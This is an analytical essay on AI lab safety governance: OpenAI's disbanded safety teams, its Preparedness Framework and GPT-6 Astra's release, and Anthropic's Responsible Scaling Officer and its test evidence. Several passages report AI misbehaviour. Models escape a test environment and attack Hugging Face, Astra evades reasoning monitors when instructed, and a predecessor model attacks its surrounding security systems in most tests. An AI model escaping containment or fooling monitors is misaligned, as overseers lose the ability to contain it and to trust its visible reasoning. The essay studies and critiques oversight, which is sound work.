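OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On May 17, he explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for computing power. In other posts, quoted in NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's main priorities for quite some time. He wanted much more of its effort to go into security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and the effects of AI on society.

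His complaint was broader than the 20% promise, which he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking. It carries weight because he made it under his own name while the company's exit terms still threatened critics' shares. But he was also one side in a long argument over resources, and an executive who expected better products to fund later safety research might have called the same refusals sensible budgeting.

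OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly the next day. In a post quoted by Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they acknowledged how hard it is to make an unfamiliar technology safe. In a longer extract, reposted on a forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales" and said that delaying releases to meet the company's safety standard would be acceptable. They did not explain why requests for chips had been refused. Kahn took the statement to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing the models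 it was developing and less into theoretical work on future ones.

Later that month OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety decisions across its projects. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead it, which put the executive whose priorities Leike had criticised in charge of reviewing them. In September the company said the committee would become an independent board committee.

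Many of the specialists left OpenAI despite the reassignments. Leike joined Anthropic by the end of May, and Sutskever founded his own company in June. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's August estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had left. The estimate includes staff outside the Superalignment team.

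In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The stronger model often outperformed its supervisor, which suggested that imperfect supervision might still draw out abilities the supervisor lacks. One of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team was productive, at least on a modest scale, but its research is weak evidence of its influence. OpenAI could publish the paper without changing a product or delaying a launch, but giving the team more GPUs meant giving another group fewer.

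### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on its own ability to handle increasingly powerful AI and on how ready the rest of the world was for it. The team existed by 2024, but its exact starting date and size don't seem to be public.

Brundage announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI was closing the team. According to NBC DFW, he left mainly because he thought his research would have more effect from outside, wanted to be less biased, and had done what he set out to do at OpenAI. He also believed that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals was ready for AGI. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Gebru's group at Google had faced similar limits.

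Neither Brundage's reasons for leaving nor OpenAI's statement to CNBC explains why the team had to close. In the statement, a spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision and looked forward to learning from his work. The economic researchers moved to a group under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Quartz, and the others went to various teams.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, described the result in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that OpenAI had let members look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, but she had given a similar account in a farewell message to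 colleagues in late 2024, when she thanked OpenAI for supporting unusual policy research and said she could no longer see a place there to continue it.

### Mission Alignment

Before AGI Readiness closed, OpenAI had started another team concerned with the long term. On September 25, 2024, the day Murati announced her departure, Altman said that Joshua Achiam would lead a group called Mission Alignment. The team was meant to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

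Accounts differ on what this meant in practice. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a team working to keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. But another version of the same TechCrunch article, quoted on the website Ftrain, describes a team that communicated the mission to the public and to OpenAI's employees. The team would need access to models and computing power for the first job, but could do the second mainly by writing and talking to people. With seven employees, it was much smaller than Superalignment.

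OpenAI broke up the team in early 2026, about sixteen months after forming it, and confirmed that it had given the members other roles. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he had left OpenAI by August and was one of several safety staff to leave that summer.

### Symbolic commitment or ordinary reorganisation

The case for calling these commitments symbolic rests mainly on Superalignment. OpenAI gained attention and job applicants from the announcement immediately, but would have to make a sacrifice only when it handed over the chips. In 2023 the size of the promise looked like evidence of sincerity, because a fifth of a company's computing power is a lot to give up for appearances. That inference fails if the team never received the computing power. If one reads the promise as most people did in 2023, the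 gap between the announcement and the budget is a plain case of policy–practice decoupling.

However, a company that cared only about appearances would probably have kept the team. OpenAI could have appointed a new leader, left 25 people on a small budget and avoided a week of bad headlines. The theory of ceremonial structure explains why organisations keep offices that do little, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI publicly closed three of them.

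OpenAI may instead have been moving specialists to where they would be more useful. Holmes took this possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Alignment researchers who work beside the people training the next model can see it earlier and may be able to change how it is trained. A separate team has to ask for access, and Superalignment's trouble getting chips shows how badly that can go. OpenAI continued in this direction in 2026, when it merged its safety and research organisations.

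This explanation fits Superalignment's technical work best and AGI Readiness much less well. A group that assesses whether a company is ready for AGI needs some independence from the people it assesses, and it loses that independence when its members are spread among those people's teams. Economic research had an obvious new place in the company, but Campbell could not find one for her own work. Mission Alignment was too small, and its job too unclear, for its closure to strongly support either view.

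Reorganisation also can't explain why executives refused the chips while Superalignment still existed. The reasons for the later departures are less clear. Some people may have left because their work no longer had a place at the company, but others may have followed Leike or accepted a better offer from a rival. It would help to know how much computing power alignment projects used before and after May 2024, and who chose those projects once the team was gone.

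On the available evidence, OpenAI's leaders probably wanted the research when they announced it, but they could always withdraw the team's resources. Moving alignment researchers into the main research groups gave them new managers and perhaps better access to models, but leaders could still take their resources away. The move also left no separate budget that an outsider could compare with the promise of July 2023.

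## OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, less than four months after Superalignment, and gave it the more immediate job of testing models close to release for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. The company's rules required executives to have those test results when deciding whether to launch a model.

### The 2023 rules

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The framework made the Preparedness team responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting the risks, and for sending regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments. The group made recommendations, executives decided, and the board could reverse their decisions.

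Testers graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without protections, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with protections was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

Formally, this gave the testers a lot of authority, because a grade of "high" on the second test ruled out a launch. But the second test was a poor measure of danger. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score low on a pathogen test, even though a user who gets around the refusals can still use its full ability. OpenAI later called the method flawed and dropped it.

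### The version of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
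|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
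| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. It had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical, so its rule was to halt further development at that level until it did.

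OpenAI also took persuasion off the list and chose to handle it through rules on political uses of its products. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

Since 2025, a launch has depended on a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, rather than on a grade, as it did in the 2023 version. This is more realistic because it focuses on whether the safeguards work, but executives can stretch a judgement more easily than a grade. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the lack of a stated level of assurance and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

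OpenAI also left the Preparedness team's name out of the 2025 text, a change that attracted less notice. It wrote only that "our team" develops the tests, and that the advisory group oversees the framework with the head of the safety organisation.

### Who recommends and who decides

Under the 2025 rules, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or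 find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

The group therefore has considerable power over diagnosis, in Abbott's sense. It approves the threat models, decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, and judges when a threshold has been crossed. It has much less power over what happens next, because "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes every final decision and may reject the group's recommendations. Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI added that executives can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster".

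There is a reasonable case for letting executives overrule the group. Someone has to be responsible for the decision, and executives might learn to avoid a committee that could block a launch indefinitely. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. If an executive overrules the group, its objection is therefore on file and colleagues can find out about it. Outsiders have less information, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major release but not to disclose whether executives overruled the group.

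The group also needs time to use its powers. When the 2025 version came out, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had been shortening its safety reviews.

### What the board's committee can halt

The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the executives. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI said the committee oversees major model releases. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

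The committee gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and can require protections, including halting a release. When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

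Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions and requests for data had held up models many other times. According to Kolter, nobody pushed back. This is the best public evidence that anyone in the chain can delay a scheduled launch. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know when or why the committee requested the delays, or how much they cost the company.

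The committee also depends heavily on the people it oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines "safety and security" decisions, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run as well as a release. In the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied, lower tail risk was associated mainly with a better board committee rather than a better-paid risk officer. If the same is true of AI companies, giving Kolter's committee a few expert staff might reduce risk more than creating another senior safety title.

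### If a competitor is less careful

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in the announcement quoted by Fortune, "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI reasons in terms of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already possible. If a rival releases a model that coaches novices in making a known pathogen, without safeguards against misuse, a terrorist can use that model instead. OpenAI's strict biology filter would then still block students but no longer prevent many attacks.

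The full clause is stricter than the announcement suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's. It must also share information to support the claim that its protections are stronger. If a company would relax its standards in a race anyway, it is better to announce the conditions beforehand than to relax them quietly.

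But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the least careful company sets the minimum for safeguards. If the rival has none, almost any filter is stronger. A second poorly protected model can also add danger, because it may be cheaper, more reliable or available to more people than the first. The condition on overall risk covers this only if the staff who assess that risk are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

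Whenever the advisory group reviews safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, even if OpenAI has not invoked the clause. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, and the company would not have to announce an adjustment.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. The clause still lets an executive argue for a weaker filter by showing that it would make little difference, rather than having to show that it is safe.

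### GPT-6 Astra's path to release

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so it tested the part of the framework that OpenAI had left unfinished.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

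Staff then had to test what Astra could do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 newer flaws. Astra did well on this too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

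OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, in which experts gave the model a target and watched without helping. After 29 hours it had broken into a widely used browser, although the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

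The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since OpenAI's definition of Critical mentions "many hardened real-world critical systems", OpenAI could have used these results as an excuse to argue that Astra fell short. OpenAI classified it as Critical anyway on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The label brought heavier duties, so the decision reflects well on whoever made it.

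In biology, Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests for High, so the company kept its High safeguards as a precaution. Astra stayed below the level for Critical on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that threshold.

Staff then wrote the Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and executives decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests that tried to get around its refusals on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. Altman told reporters Astra had also gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

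The executives launched Astra despite a known weakness in its monitoring. OpenAI relied partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place, which may have justified the launch. But it published only a summary of the Safeguards Report, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the advisory group wanted more time. There does not seem to be a public record of what the board's committee did about Astra either.

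### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. Afterward it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical.

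eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework. The April 2025 version was still the latest when Not For Private Gain reviewed the matter in September. The group argued that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have been applying standards it had already set.

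OpenAI can fairly reply that the rule required it to specify safeguards, not publish them, and it says it restarted the large run only after its new requirements were in place. But OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding whether its own model met it, so staff who thought the safeguards were too weak had no earlier text to cite.

The August overhaul gave safety staff more control over training than the framework had given them over launches. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the process that caused it stops, according to eWeek. Whoever wants to continue must therefore show that it is safe to do so, whereas executives can go ahead with a launch despite an objection. OpenAI also required an alignment test before Astra could be used more widely inside the company. Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to the new security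 standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI did not visibly strengthen the advisory group in the same way. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes determinations that staff may review with the group, under the board committee's oversight. This seems looser than the 2025 procedure, in which the group received a report on every covered model, but the two descriptions may concern different decisions. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws.

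### From Madry to Scandinaro

Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led Preparedness from the start. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a research project on AI reasoning. Altman said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team as part of unifying the company's safety work. Weng left OpenAI that November. Quiñonero Candela gave up the job in 2025 and went on to run the company's recruiting.

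In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new Head of Preparedness, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. In February 2026 he announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro was the fourth person to hold or share the job in less than two and a half years.

After each change, the new head had to build relationships with the research and product managers whose launches they might want to delay. The 2025 framework does not mention a Head of Preparedness, so Scandinaro's title gave him no formal part in launch decisions. He would have had to influence them through the advisory group or his own managers. Still, the turnover doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected the work. Madry's new project was important to the company, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have offered so much money for a post it didn't care about.

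### July 2026: what is agreed and what is disputed

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in a memo that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced him on an interim basis. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new position of vice-president of research and safety. Wired first reported the changes, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* summarised its report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

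In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. The company called this part of a "streamlining process" before selling shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

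OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". In an August 18 update, Constantin noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story, and admitted publishing the original article without asking OpenAI for comment.

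Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, but they dispute whether these people still form a team. Nobody claims that OpenAI stopped the testing, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

Whether the specialists form a team is partly a matter of definition, but some of it could be checked. A team normally has its own manager and budget, and someone responsible for its overall conclusions. According to OpenAI, the specialists' common manager is Jain, who runs all of the company's safety work. The spokesperson did not mention Scandinaro. It is also unclear who combines the findings on different dangers into one assessment.

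Somebody needs to consider the risks together, because they interact. OpenAI's 2025 framework warned that a model which could both act alone for long periods and get past technical controls might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist might notice one of these abilities and a specialist in AI self-improvement the other. The advisory group receives all the reports, so it could connect the two, but only if the specialists included them.

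Breaking up the team would not have violated the 2025 framework, which no longer named it. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to assign the work to someone else in writing. Testing clearly continued, because OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra about a week after the reported closure. If the reorganisation did any harm, it more likely affected which dangers the testers looked for or how hard they argued about the results.

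### Close to the models or independent of them

Chen's case for integration is strongest for problems that arise during training. Researchers who work on training can change the data or how the model is rewarded before such changes become as expensive as the red-teamers in China found them to be.

OpenAI made such changes to Astra, then ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects. These must have begun before July, so the result supports working closely with model developers but provides little evidence about the effect of the new reporting lines.

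Putting one person in charge of both research and safety can also make it easier to stop a training run. In August, Glaese said researchers could not proceed until their runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A head of safety with no authority over research would have had to ask for this, much as Superalignment had to ask for chips.

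The danger is that a tester with bad news now reports to someone who is also responsible for research progress, and who might settle a disagreement before it reaches the advisory group. Nobody outside would know the disagreement had existed. Even a well-meaning manager who has to weigh risk against progress every day will probably accept an inconclusive result more often than someone whose only job is to worry about the risk.

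Risk managers in other industries try to prevent this with a "three lines" model, in which separate groups run an activity, monitor its risks, and audit the first two groups. At OpenAI, one vice-president is now responsible for both running the activity and monitoring its risks. The closest equivalent to the audit group is a committee of part-time directors with no known staff.

Events so far don't settle the argument. Safety had its own head when the models that attacked Hugging Face first got out of their test environment, so a separate safety organisation doesn't guarantee containment. After the reorganisation, OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development, and in September it shelved another model that fell short in alignment tests. Those decisions were costly, but OpenAI made them just after a public scandal, and even the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed tended to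 get their way at such times. A better test would be how OpenAI handles a disputed result when there has been no recent scandal and a rival is about to launch.

OpenAI could keep some of the benefits of both arrangements. Researchers who improve a model's behaviour could stay under Glaese, while the people who measure its dangers could report directly to the board's committee. Their head could have the same written protection against dismissal as James Lam's risk officer at E*Trade Bank. The testers would still need early access to models, and some researchers might be less open with colleagues who reported to the board. But outside companies such as Irregular already test OpenAI's models before release, so testers can get early access without belonging to the research organisation. Preparedness was supposed to measure dangers as well as help contain them, and being part of research helps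 the measuring less and could harm it more.

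## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the problem of inconclusive tests

OpenAI's framework gives its head of Preparedness no formal part in launch decisions. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve decisions to develop or release models. None of the ethics teams at Google, Microsoft or Twitter had that power. But the available tests often can't settle the questions the officer has to decide.

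### What the officer can decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees its implementation (including whether the work gets enough resources), handles reports of breaches, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer has a say in both whether a model has crossed a threshold and what to do next, while OpenAI's advisory group judges the first but can only make recommendations on the second.

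Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and expanded the officer's duties in October 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then chief technology officer, held the post until about that time. Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder and was chief science officer, succeeded him, and Anthropic does not appear to have named anyone else since.

Both men therefore did the job while holding another senior position. Colleagues will find a co-founder hard to ignore, and Kaplan would probably score well on the measures of standing that Ellul and Yerramilli used for banks. But a chief science officer also wants research to advance, and the policy may require him to slow it down. Mia Glaese has a similar conflict at OpenAI.

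Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a report on the risks of its models and colleagues criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. This wording suggests that both must agree, but the policy does not specify what happens if they don't. It also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. James Lam made sure to put these points in writing at E*Trade Bank.

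The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of these decisions only afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Both bodies must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals. This check is useful because a company in a race can always make that argument. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The officer helps write the rules he interprets, since he and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

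Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously or not, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect people who report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep former employees from raising safety concerns. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), employees can now also ask informally whether something might break the rules.

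These channels work best for clear breaches. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy without updating the text. An employee could have reported either. But where the policy leaves the officer to decide whether the evidence is good enough, an employee who thinks the decision was wrong may have no breach to report.

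Anthropic does not appear to have published any case in which the officer refused something the chief executive wanted, so it is unknown whether the office would survive such a dispute.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as a properly run trial in which it guides a novice through making a pathogen. Ruling the ability out would mean showing that no user could succeed, whatever prompts or added tools they used and however long they tried. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem and accepts that no finite set of tests can solve it for a general-purpose model, because the variety of possible inputs is effectively unlimited.

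A model can fail a dangerous task many times in testing and still be able to do it. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail 100 independent attempts in a row in about one of every 20 such tests, so testers who see 100 straight failures can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 straight failures.

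Even this assumes that attackers are no better than testers at getting the model to perform. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of badly underestimating the models was low.

Testers often can't run the dangerous task itself, so they use an easier one. If a model fails the easier task, they can be fairly confident that it would fail the real one. Once a model passes, the test is "saturated" and can no longer show whether the model is able to do the real task. As models improve, more of them produce this inconclusive result.

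A safety framework therefore has to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's 2024 rewrite of its framework put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead. Staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and running a list of tests fixed in advance was no longer enough. Anthropic reasoned that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change gave experts more discretion, but it also meant that an inconclusive result should lead to stronger protections.

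### May 2025: treating "unknown" as dangerous

Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a wide range of tests before release. The tests did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but staff could not rule it out as they had for earlier models.

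Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could keep its existing protections only if the model was far enough from the threshold. Otherwise it needed a stronger set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. The protections include filters that check conversations for dangerous biology, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against model theft.

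This is good evidence that the policy affected a release. Filters cost money to run and turn away some legitimate users, and Anthropic could have truthfully told the public that no test had proved the model dangerous. But the decision was easier because Anthropic had been preparing the protections since at least October 2024 and did not have to cancel the launch.

Shortly before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which from May 14 no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the model's refusals, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model hardly changed the risk. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to know whether Anthropic had changed its analysis or could not meet the old standard in time.

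The filters also had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover conversations by outside contractors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August disclosures, an "internal use" label exempted the traffic, and about 50,000 people were involved.

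Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic admitted that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. The safety staff had won the stronger protections but failed to check that they were switched on everywhere, an accidental case of policy–practice decoupling.

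### February 2026: asking sixteen employees

Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for automating research, because AI that does AI research could accelerate every other danger. In early 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had used programming and research tasks to show that its models fell short of this, but Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of them. On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental setup. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up on that task with about 40 hours of expert work.

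So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

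METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this evidence that spring. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and the sixteenth person's view was unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

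The limited choice of answers was a bigger problem than the miscount. Suppose all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job. Each would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the threshold had been met. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", because the survey was meant to support a claim that the risk was very low.

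METR also criticised the wording of the survey. The title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But even without pressure, following up with only one side can bias the result, because some of the other eleven might also have misread the question.

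METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their own work. In its earlier experiment, software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The same error would lead staff to overrate a model, so the survey's biases may not all have favoured Anthropic.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a whole field. Anthropic could not have known about that public use when it decided to release the model. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the evidence it presented was too weak to establish that.

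Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in February, when it wrote that ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. These reports assess whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work and what would stop it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already tried the format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and found the risk very low but not fully negligible.

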